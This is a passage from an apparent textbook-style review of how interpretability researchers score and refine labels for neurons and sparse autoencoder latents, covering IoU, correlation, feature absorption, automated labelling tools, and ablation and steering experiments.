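| Label "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Label "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Label "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Label "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

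"Animal" has perfect specificity, because there is always an animal in the picture when the neuron is active, but its sensitivity is imperfect. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect sensitivity but low specificity. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. Another common score, F1, equals 2B / (A + L) and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. It is 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat", 1 for "pet" and 0.67 for "animal".

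Researchers often measure specificity alone, by showing people the inputs that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits. This takes less work because nobody has to judge any other inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. It rated the text that activated each latent from 0 (the label was irrelevant) to 3 (the label fitted cleanly). High ratings for a Golden Gate Bridge latent are good evidence that the text is about the bridge when the latent is active, but not evidence about how many mentions of the bridge fail to activate the latent.

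### Testing the scores

A good score should fall when someone makes a correct label worse. Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this idea. In the missing labels test, they change a random half of the 1s in a correct label's list to 0s, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they change enough random 0s to 1s to double the number of 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad.

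They applied both tests to 18 scores, using real units from vision and language models and simulated units that matched a property exactly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every test. Only five passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC.

Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together. If aᵢ is the unit's activity on input i, cᵢ is the corresponding entry for the label, and there are n inputs, then

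correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. In the pets example, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". For "animal" it is undefined, because every picture contains an animal and so the label's list never varies. To test that label with correlation, a researcher would have to add pictures without animals.

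Cosine similarity is correlation calculated without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is useful when the label's list contains degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no values. It summarises specificity and sensitivity across every cut-off for counting the property as present.

On the real units, correlation fell in more than 99% of cases in both tests. IoU fell in 94% of cases with missing labels and almost 100% with extra ones. Specificity fell in 99% of cases with missing labels but never with extra ones, since adding to a label can't reduce the share of active inputs it covers. Sensitivity fell in nearly every case with extra labels but in only 46% with missing ones, because removing labels at random is about as likely to raise sensitivity slightly as to lower it.

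Real labels don't go wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories. They replaced a correct label with either its next broader category or its largest subcategory in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five scores still did well, and a few others became noticeably better at detecting labels that were too broad, perhaps because the next category up is often more than twice the size of the correct one.

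A score can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Adding a constant to a unit's activity changes the cosine similarity score, even though the next layer could easily cancel the constant out. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activity of every unit in one network, cosine similarity became almost useless for finding the right labels, while none of the other scores changed.

They also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, AUPRC with 0.84, IoU and F1 with 0.81, and specificity with 0.67. Sensitivity got 0.80, almost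 as high as IoU, despite failing the missing labels test. Most of the wrong labels here are probably unrelated to the neuron, which makes them easier to reject than a label that is nearly right. Neurons in the last layer may also differ from those in the middle of a network, which researchers most need to label.

### Why rare properties cause trouble

Most of the failures happen because many units, SAE latents in particular, are active on very few inputs, and several popular scores mostly reflect the inputs where the unit is inactive.

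Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and one label describes exactly those 10. A broader label covers the same 10 plus 10 others, and a narrower one covers only 5 of the original 10. The table compares some of the scores for these labels. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the label correctly predicts whether the unit is active. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for inputs where the unit is active and one for inputs where it isn't. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activity on inputs the label covers minus its average activity on all other inputs, with activity counted as 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

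| Score | Exact label (10 inputs) | Too broad (20 inputs) | Too narrow (5 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| Specificity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad label predicts activity on 20 inputs and is wrong about 10 of them, yet its accuracy is 99.9% because it correctly predicts inactivity on the other 9,980. Balanced accuracy also stays high, because the 10 mistakes are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 inactive inputs. If the unit were active on half of all inputs, doubling the label's coverage would reduce accuracy from 1 to 0.5. As activity becomes rarer, this drop shrinks towards zero, while the drop in IoU, F1 and correlation stays large.

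To avoid looking through thousands of inactive inputs, researchers often build a test set from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly plus a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each. Correlation, which had passed both tests on the full data, failed both on this smaller set. In the extra labels test, the correlation score fell in only 60% of cases, because a random sample of 25 inputs will seldom include any of the rare ones that a broad label wrongly covers. Without those inputs, the score comes close to measuring specificity alone.

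When a label is tested on more inputs, mistakes by human raters can lower its score even if the label is perfect. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs have a property, and raters correctly recognise it in all 10 but also report it by mistake in 1% of the rest. They will make about 100 false reports, and the correlation for a perfect label will drop from 1 to 0.3. Using more raters reduces the errors but costs more.

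*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) was the first study to calculate a proper correlation score for neuron labels from crowd workers' judgments. It used importance sampling, in which raters see the most informative inputs more often and the calculation corrects for the uneven selection. This cut the cost of labelling about thirtyfold and, together with other savings, lowered the estimated total from $108,000 to $720. The results are still rough. In the supplement to the 2026 version, Oikarinen (2026) chooses three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, and expects an error of around 20–25% in the correlation.

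### How early labels went wrong

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe the result, a neuron could seem to encode a single, simple concept in one collection of text and do something completely different in another. A researcher with only one collection could therefore have written a sensible label that missed much of what the neuron responded to.

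Directions produced the same illusion as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to ordinary collections of text containing only a small fraction of the sentences people could write. Oikarinen and colleagues add that looking only at the strongest activations is part of the problem.

OpenAI's 2023 project scored labels numerically instead of relying on human impressions. As Paulo and colleagues describe the method, known as simulation scoring, GPT-4 uses a label to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and took this to mean that the labels accounted for most of what the neurons did when they were most active. It also found that most of those neurons were not very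 interesting.

The choice of passages was a weakness. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that OpenAI ran its model on 50,000 examples and wrote each neuron's label from the 20 that activated it most strongly. Scoring a label on random passages alone was difficult because neurons are rarely active on them. OpenAI therefore scored each label on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random.

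Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation what this mixture can miss. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label says "2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error will show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

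If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance is about 0.5%. The rest of the time the label can get a perfect score, even though its sensitivity would be only 0.5 on a test that used both years equally often.

So Huang and colleagues designed a stricter test and applied it to 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To look for labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether each sentence activated the neuron. To look for labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fitted the label.

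Sensitivity averaged 0.64 and specificity 0.50. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random. The labels therefore contained real information, but about half of what activated the neurons didn't fit them. OpenAI's score didn't predict the F1 score among these neurons (the correlation was −0.1). Any relationship would be hard to detect because all 300 of OpenAI's scores were between 0.8 and 1, but a researcher still couldn't find the trustworthy labels by picking the highest scores.

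The test was strict in counting a neuron as active whenever its activity was above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much against the label as a strong one. But some of the errors were clearly more than faint responses. A neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was just as active when Huang and colleagues replaced words such as "negligible" and "minor" with "drastic" and "major". The neuron may respond to the size of a change in either direction, in which case the label describes only half of what it responds to.

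Another neuron was labeled "days of the week". It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it tended not to activate on days that didn't follow "on". The label was therefore both too narrow and too broad. Broadening or narrowing it alone wouldn't fix it, because it left out the preposition.

### Tests on newly written text

Rare properties are less of a problem if researchers can produce as many examples as they need. Huang and colleagues did this with sentences written to fit a label. But if the unit does not activate on such a sentence, either the label is wrong or the unit responds erratically.

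To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) left out the label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a small version of GPT-4.1 to write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials they also gave the model an automatically generated label for the latent, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. When they inspected the labels, some looked too general and imprecise.

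The main results come from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of their labels, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Most latents did well, but some with high scores on the standard test failed to activate on most of the text their labels seemed to describe. If such a latent were labeled "harmful requests", someone using it to monitor a model would miss most harmful requests.

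Tian and colleagues tested whether the new passages had failed to activate a latent because they weren't similar enough to the text that does activate it. They mixed 62 failed passages with passages that had succeeded and passages written for other latents. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, compared each one with examples of the latent's activating text. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the latent, and rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

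This is good evidence that the language model performed its task well. It doesn't show that the latents responded inconsistently, because the raters could judge only the similarities they noticed. Most people would say that "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery shopping" belongs with sentences about things that happen on Wednesday or on Friday. But the neuron that Huang and colleagues studied depended on the word "on", which is easy to overlook and which the Thursday sentence lacks. Some of the latents with low sensitivity may likewise respond quite consistently to a narrower property that neither the raters nor the language model noticed.

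Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in seven types of SAE. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead. The averages cover only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that still activated when the researchers shortened their passages. This excluded about half of the latents in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. Nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are, and they include the rare ones that might matter most for safety.

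Examples written by a language model can also lack variety. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, considers a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A language model asked for sentences containing "stop" might write many with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop", which would leave part of what activates the latent untested. If every sentence contained "don't stop", even the overly broad label "the word stop" would get a perfect sensitivity score.

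Many tests based on generated examples also wrongly assume that ordinary inputs from a dataset never contain the property. They compare these inputs with generated ones that do contain it, so some ordinary inputs are counted as lacking a property they have. Researchers have tended to choose scores that this error affects little, such as the mean activation difference, but those scores also fail to penalize labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity on the generated inputs and specificity on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did.

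### Properties that always occur together

All of these scores depend only on the two lists, one for the unit's activity and one for the labelled property. If two properties are present in the same test inputs, their lists are identical and both labels get the same scores. In the pets example, "pet" gets a perfect IoU. So does "animal whose English name has three letters", because that is true of the dogs and the cat but not of the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. As with the red octagons in the road-sign network, only a new kind of picture, such as a hamster or a fox, would separate the two labels.

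Rival labels in real data are usually more plausible than this, so they are harder to notice. If people mostly photograph their pets indoors, a unit that responds to furniture could pass for a pet detector. The rival doesn't have to match perfectly. Suppose 10 inputs out of 10,000 activate a unit. One property is present in only those 10, and a second is present in the same 10 and one more. Their correlations with the unit are 1 and 0.95, a gap much smaller than the error that Oikarinen expects from three raters and 180 inputs. To tell the labels apart, someone has to think of the second property and then look for inputs where only one of the two is present.

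OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that even its high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only described a correlation. It gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or might be part of a mechanism that counts sentences. Both descriptions predict activity on every full stop and nowhere else, so no choice of text can distinguish them, and a researcher has to change the neuron's activity and see what happens to the output.

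## How researchers find the detail that is missing

A low score shows that a label doesn't match a unit's activity, but not where or why. To improve the label, someone has to look at the inputs where the two differ and work out what those inputs have in common. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worked through what are still some of the clearest examples. They chose latents for properties that a simple program can detect, so they could check each latent on millions of tokens without human raters.

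### The Arabic script latent

Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. This let the team score each token s by how much more common it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

By this test, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The 19% that don't match the label are concentrated where the latent is weakly active. When it is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% when its activity is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, so weak activity is still evidence of Arabic, though much weaker evidence than strong activity. When the team weighted each token by the latent's activity on it, most of the total came from Arabic text.

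The latent was also inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample of passages, it missed five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent that responds to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer caused a different gap, because it splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, each holding half of the character's computer code. The latent is usually active only on the second token, and a third latent is active on the first.

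"Arabic script" is therefore a good short label, but it omits that other latents cover part of the script, which matters to anyone who wants to use this latent to detect Arabic. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the test. A researcher who saw only that number wouldn't know that some of the shortfall came from two specific, predictable gaps.

A latent for Hebrew had a lower correlation, 0.55, perhaps partly for the same reason. When the tokenizer splits Hebrew characters, most begin with the same token, and a separate latent responds to that token and predicts the rest of the character.

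### When the test is at fault

Another latent is active on long strings of A, T, C and G, the letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA. The automatic test looked for random strings of those four letters. It considered at least two tokens together, because a single token such as "CAT" could be an ordinary word. The latent's correlation with this test was 0.8, but the latent was often weakly active where the test found no DNA.

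When the team read a sample of the disagreements, the latent's activity did indicate DNA in all but two. The test had missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, such as "TGG AGT". The latent was even active on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA but come just before it (5' marks one end of a strand). A score would count the disagreements as false alarms, and a researcher might conclude that the label was too narrow.

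In one case, the test detected DNA where the latent was inactive, but the latent became active on the next token. The latent may not activate on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, perhaps because a few letters aren't enough to distinguish DNA from other text. The label "DNA" therefore needs only a small addition, and most of the correction should be made to the test.

The correlation for base64 was much lower, at 0.38. The test accepted any string of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, which the team believes was too broad and caused most of the mismatch. For example, hexadecimal, another way of writing computer data, uses only digits and the letters A to F, so every hexadecimal string passes the test even though a separate latent responds to hexadecimal.

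Some of the mismatch was real, because the latent also did not activate on single digits inside genuine base64. Another of the SAE's three base64 latents responds to those digits. The rule for the latent that responds to encoded readable text was hard to find because it isn't visible in the passages. The clue was "ICAgICAg", a token that activated this latent particularly strongly. Base64 writes every three characters of text as four, and "ICAg" stands for three spaces, so the token stands for six spaces in a row.

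This suggested that the latent might respond to strings that decode to ordinary text. The team took the passages that most activated each of the three latents and searched them for stretches that decode to readable characters. They found such stretches only in the passages for this latent.

Comparing SAEs of different sizes can also reveal that a label is missing a detail, even when the label has no exceptions. In the team's smallest SAE, some latents were each active on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This was suspicious because the model has a simpler way to adjust its predictions after a particular token and shouldn't need this layer to do it. Larger SAEs had many latents for "P", which were active in different contexts and had different effects on the predicted next token. The label "the token P" was accurate for the original latent, but it left out that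 the network processes "P" differently in different contexts.

### Feature absorption

The gaps in the Arabic and base64 latents follow rules that a longer label could include. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied gaps that look arbitrary. The researchers used the first letters of words because anyone can check the answer for any word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read that letter from the model's activity on the new word.

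The team looked for latents that did the same job in SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe. None of the SAEs did as well as the probe. In very sparse SAEs, the chosen latents tended to have high specificity but low sensitivity, and in less sparse ones it was the other way round.

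One latent seemed to respond to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Since that latent should be active on "short" anyway, the team had to show that it was also supplying the first-letter information.

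The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the team removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating what was left had no significant effect. So information about the first letter of "short" was reaching the rest of the model through the "short" latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

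The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, the model's activity on it is s + w, while on other S words it includes s without w. Now let δ be a number from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Suppose that on the word "short" the S latent has an activity of 1 − δ, and the "short" latent has an activity of 1 and the direction w + δs. The reconstruction is

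(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

which is exact whatever δ is. The penalty for "short" is λ(2 − δ), so it is lowest when δ is 1 and the S latent is completely silent. This version of the proof lets the "short" latent's direction grow longer than one. If the SAE holds its directions at length one, the penalty still falls, from 2λ to about 1.41λ, just as it did for the blue square. The S latent survives because other S words still need it, and it looks perfectly sensible until someone tries "short".

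Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if both were present. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiment, reports that the specific feature's latent had an activity of 1.42 in those cases, close to the predicted 1.41. The four feature directions were perpendicular and there was a latent available for each, so neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can explain the result.

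Absorption can also weaken a latent without silencing it. The team let the general feature's strength vary slightly. Its latent had an activity of 1.00 when the feature appeared alone at full strength, but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. With both features present, the latent went silent if the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. So weak activity doesn't always mean that the labelled property is only faintly present.

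To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a case only if one other latent was slightly aligned with the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma and a few trained on smaller Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, because this method misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents on the word itself has little effect.

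*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to partial absorption, to several latents at once and to all layers. It calculated how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, instead of ablating latents. Of the seven SAE designs it compared, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, though they were slightly worse at reconstruction. In this design, the latents at the start of the list must also reconstruct the activity on their own, so a general latent is less likely to stay inactive on "short" when a specific one fires. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds hierarchies into the SAE and uses the same first-letter test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends that test to families of related concepts.

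A latent can miss some of the words its label covers for reasons other than absorption. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, one latent responds to words that start with a capital L and another to words that start with a lowercase l. This is ordinary feature splitting, and both latents are easy to label accurately. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes very sparse SAEs in which the best latents for a letter were active on only 9–70% of the words starting with that letter, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. None of the latents in those SAEs represented the letter, so "starts with S" would have been the wrong label for any of them.

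A label can also name the right letter but apply it to the wrong token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found 114 latents in a model's final layer that relate to the first letter of the next token, not the current one. They raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. Some affect any short token that starts with "b", for example, while others affect only longer tokens that start with "br".

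### Tools that test and revise labels

Checking for gaps by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 read the ten passages that most activate a latent and propose four labels. For each label, GPT-5 writes a sentence that should activate the latent if the label is right, and the system measures the latent's activation on that sentence. GPT-5 then accepts the label, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. At the end, it combines the accepted labels, so the description of a polysemantic latent can have several parts.

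SAGE tested the labels of two latents with near misses, which are inputs that resemble the ones that activate a latent but lack one property that might matter. The first latent, in Qwen3-4B, had the automatic label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Its activity was zero on "won't" and "don't", so the revised label covers only "can't". The second latent had a label about locks in computer programs. It stayed at its baseline on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", so the new label excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

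Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's for ten latents in each of four layers of three models. Their main score, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the latent to at least half its highest level in the original ten passages. Across the 12 layers, it averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. They also used the labels to predict activity on other passages. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia, a much smaller difference.

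Generative accuracy mainly measures sensitivity, so it can't show that a label is broad enough. If the Qwen latent had responded to every "n't" contraction, the label "can't" could still have got a perfect score, because every sentence written from it would contain "can't". The latent's zero activity on "won't" and "don't" is the evidence for the narrower label. SAGE also starts from only the strongest examples, so it could miss a meaning that appears only at weaker activity unless one of its own sentences happens to reveal it.

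In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write labels directly from a latent's direction. They first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The model then proposed several labels for each latent, and another model wrote texts to fit each label. They scored each label by the highest activity that any of its texts produced in the latent, then trained the model for two more rounds to favour labels with higher scores.

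Neuronpedia's label for one Gemma 2 9B latent was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about web pages written from that label did not activate the latent. SAEExplainer's label described the programming language Dart and named several of its components. A text written from that label produced an activity of 135.54, well above the highest value on Neuronpedia, 80.59. For a latent about ships, the label changed over the training rounds from naval ships and their specifications to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy. The label's generative accuracy rose from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1.

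In six tests on three models, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 27–58%, compared with 16–38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Much of that gain doesn't require special training, though. When He and colleagues had Neuronpedia use GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the labels, SAEExplainer led the better of the two by only 3 to 9 percentage points. SAEExplainer also requires a language model whose internal dimensions match those of the model under study.

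Another drawback of rewarding the highest activity is that a label listing many specific terms will produce texts that contain all of them. The Dart text mentioned several of the language's components, so its high score doesn't show which ones the latent responds to or whether all of them are necessary.

He and colleagues also looked for very different latents with very similar labels, a sign that at least one label has left something out. In a sample of 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of this problem was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's labels and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The check needs no new test sentences, but it can miss a label that is distinctive but wrong.

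In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to write a label from a latent's direction, but without test sentences or revision. They trained it on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality check. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting, enduring and eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The shorter label fits better, because "forever" was consistently the token that activated the latent most.

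The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52.3% of latents in one test set and 56.1% in another with stricter quality checks. This SAE's training method prioritises latents near the start of its list, and agreement for those reached 80.5%. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. By this measure, "forever" could even count as an error because it differs from the less precise original label. Meng and colleagues ran each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

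The experiments on absorption show another weakness of working from directions alone. In the artificial example, the general latent's direction still matched its feature perfectly after absorption, and only the encoder had changed to keep the latent from activating. A label based on the S latent's direction could therefore be "starts with S", with no sign that "short" was an exception. Someone has to run the word through the model to discover the exception.

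### A procedure for investigating a label

The hand-worked cases and the automated tools suggest a fairly general procedure:

1. Examine inputs from every level of the unit's activity. Bricken and colleagues divided the range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each.
2. Collect inputs that have the labelled property but don't activate the unit.
3. Write near misses that change one property at a time.
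4. Check which other units are active on the silent cases.
5. Decide whether the test, the label or the unit is at fault.

One of SAEExplainer's own examples shows why near misses are worth the effort. GPT-5 had labelled a Llama latent as responding to present-tense verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs produced no activity. SAEExplainer's label describes film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text listing three such titles strongly activated the latent. That rules out the verb label, but it doesn't show that the latent has anything to do with films. Four short sentences would distinguish the main possibilities, with 1 meaning that the latent should be active:

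| Possible label | "We watched *The Dog Hates Mondays*." | "We watched *The Dog Loves Mondays*." | "Hates mornings, likes tea." | "She hates Mondays." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film titles containing "Hates" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any film title | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hates" with a capital letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The word "hates" in any form | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In practice, a researcher would want many sentences of each type, since any single sentence might contain something else that affects the latent.

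The test is at fault if a close reading of the disputed inputs shows that the unit's activity was right, as it did for "TGG AGT". The label is at fault if the exceptions share a property that would let a reader predict new ones, as when a latent responds to "can't" but not to "won't". If the exceptions share only the fact that a more specific unit is active on each of them, the fault is in the unit, because of how the SAE divided up the activity. Rewording the label won't help much in that case, but the researcher could use several latents together as one detector or try a different SAE design. The unit is also at fault if it responds to several unrelated things.

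### When an exception is only noise

Some exceptions don't belong in a label because covering them would make it longer but no more informative. For example, interference from other features can produce faint activity in a unit. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make its weak activity less consistent. In their small model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activity, so they consider it most important to interpret the strong activity correctly.

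Researchers can also check whether the exception repeats. If a latent missed a tenth of Arabic tokens at random, the chance that it would miss five given occurrences of "al-" would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five misses out of five would therefore be strong evidence of a pattern. But a researcher who searches through enough gaps will find a few that share something by coincidence, so the calculation is reliable only if they think of the pattern first and then check it on new passages.

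An exception that looks arbitrary can still be systematic. Nothing about the meaning or spelling of "short" explains why the S latent should miss it, but the SAE's encoder consistently keeps the latent from activating on that word. An exception can also be important even if it has little effect on the average score. If a latent for deception didn't activate on one rare kind of lie because a more specific latent had absorbed that case, the deception latent's scores would hardly change, but anyone using it to monitor a model would miss every lie of that kind.

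## Whether the network uses the property the label names

Even a label that predicts a unit's activity perfectly may be wrong about what the network does with that activity. Hu and colleagues separate three claims that researchers often run together. For a latent labelled "Arabic script", they would be:

1. The information is present. Someone who saw only the latent's activity could tell whether the text was Arabic.
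2. The network uses the information. Changing the latent's activity would change what the network does.
3. The network uses it in a particular role, such as making Arabic letters more likely to come next.

Presence is the easiest of these to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that the network uses the property. A good enough classifier can tell from a photo's pixels that it shows a cat, so the pixels contain that information. Researchers can work out what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

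Joshi and colleagues point out that the usual scores for automatic labels provide only this weakest kind of evidence, because they test whether a label predicts a unit's activity. In their example, activity in some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may have registered something else, perhaps that the request mentions a weapon, which causes both the activity and the refusal. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal on the prompts tested. But it might not be how the model usually refuses, and the effect might disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

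To establish what role a feature plays, researchers need rival explanations that predict different effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on every full stop. If the neuron signals that a capital letter should follow, ablating it should make the next word less likely to start with a capital. If it helps to count sentences, ablating it should cause errors later, such as the model continuing past the third sentence when it has to write exactly three. Showing only that ablation has some effect wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

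### Removing the Arabic latent and forcing it up

An SAE learns only from a layer's activity, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the network ignores. Because the SAE's training doesn't use a latent's effect on the output, that effect is independent evidence about the latent's label.

To ablate the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues ran their small model up to the layer in question, subtracted the latent's contribution, zd, from the layer's activity, x, and ran the rest of the model as usual. Here z is the latent's activity and d is its direction. The model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, and more so where the latent had been more active. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, which the latent normally makes less likely.

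Forcing the latent up had the matching effect, since the model then continued a list of numbers with Arabic script.

Ablation tests whether the network relies on a unit where it is normally active, while steering tests how later layers respond when the unit is made active where it normally isn't. The results can differ when several units carry the same information, because removing one may have little effect even though increasing its activity has a large effect. For the Arabic latent, the two tests give consistent results, although other latents activate on the parts of the script where it does not.

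An intervention can also show whether an exception to a label is a mistake. When the team ablated the DNA latent, the model got worse at predicting the letters that follow the punctuation in "5'-TCT", so the latent's activity on that punctuation was useful.

### Networks that compensate

Bricken and colleagues' model has only one layer, so little can happen between the latent and the output. In a deeper network, later parts can react to an intervention. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers ablated some attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from input to input.

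Suppose a head adds 4 points to the model's score for the right answer, and a later component that normally adds nothing adds 3 points when the head is ablated. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 1 point, so a researcher would conclude that the head adds 1 point instead of 4.

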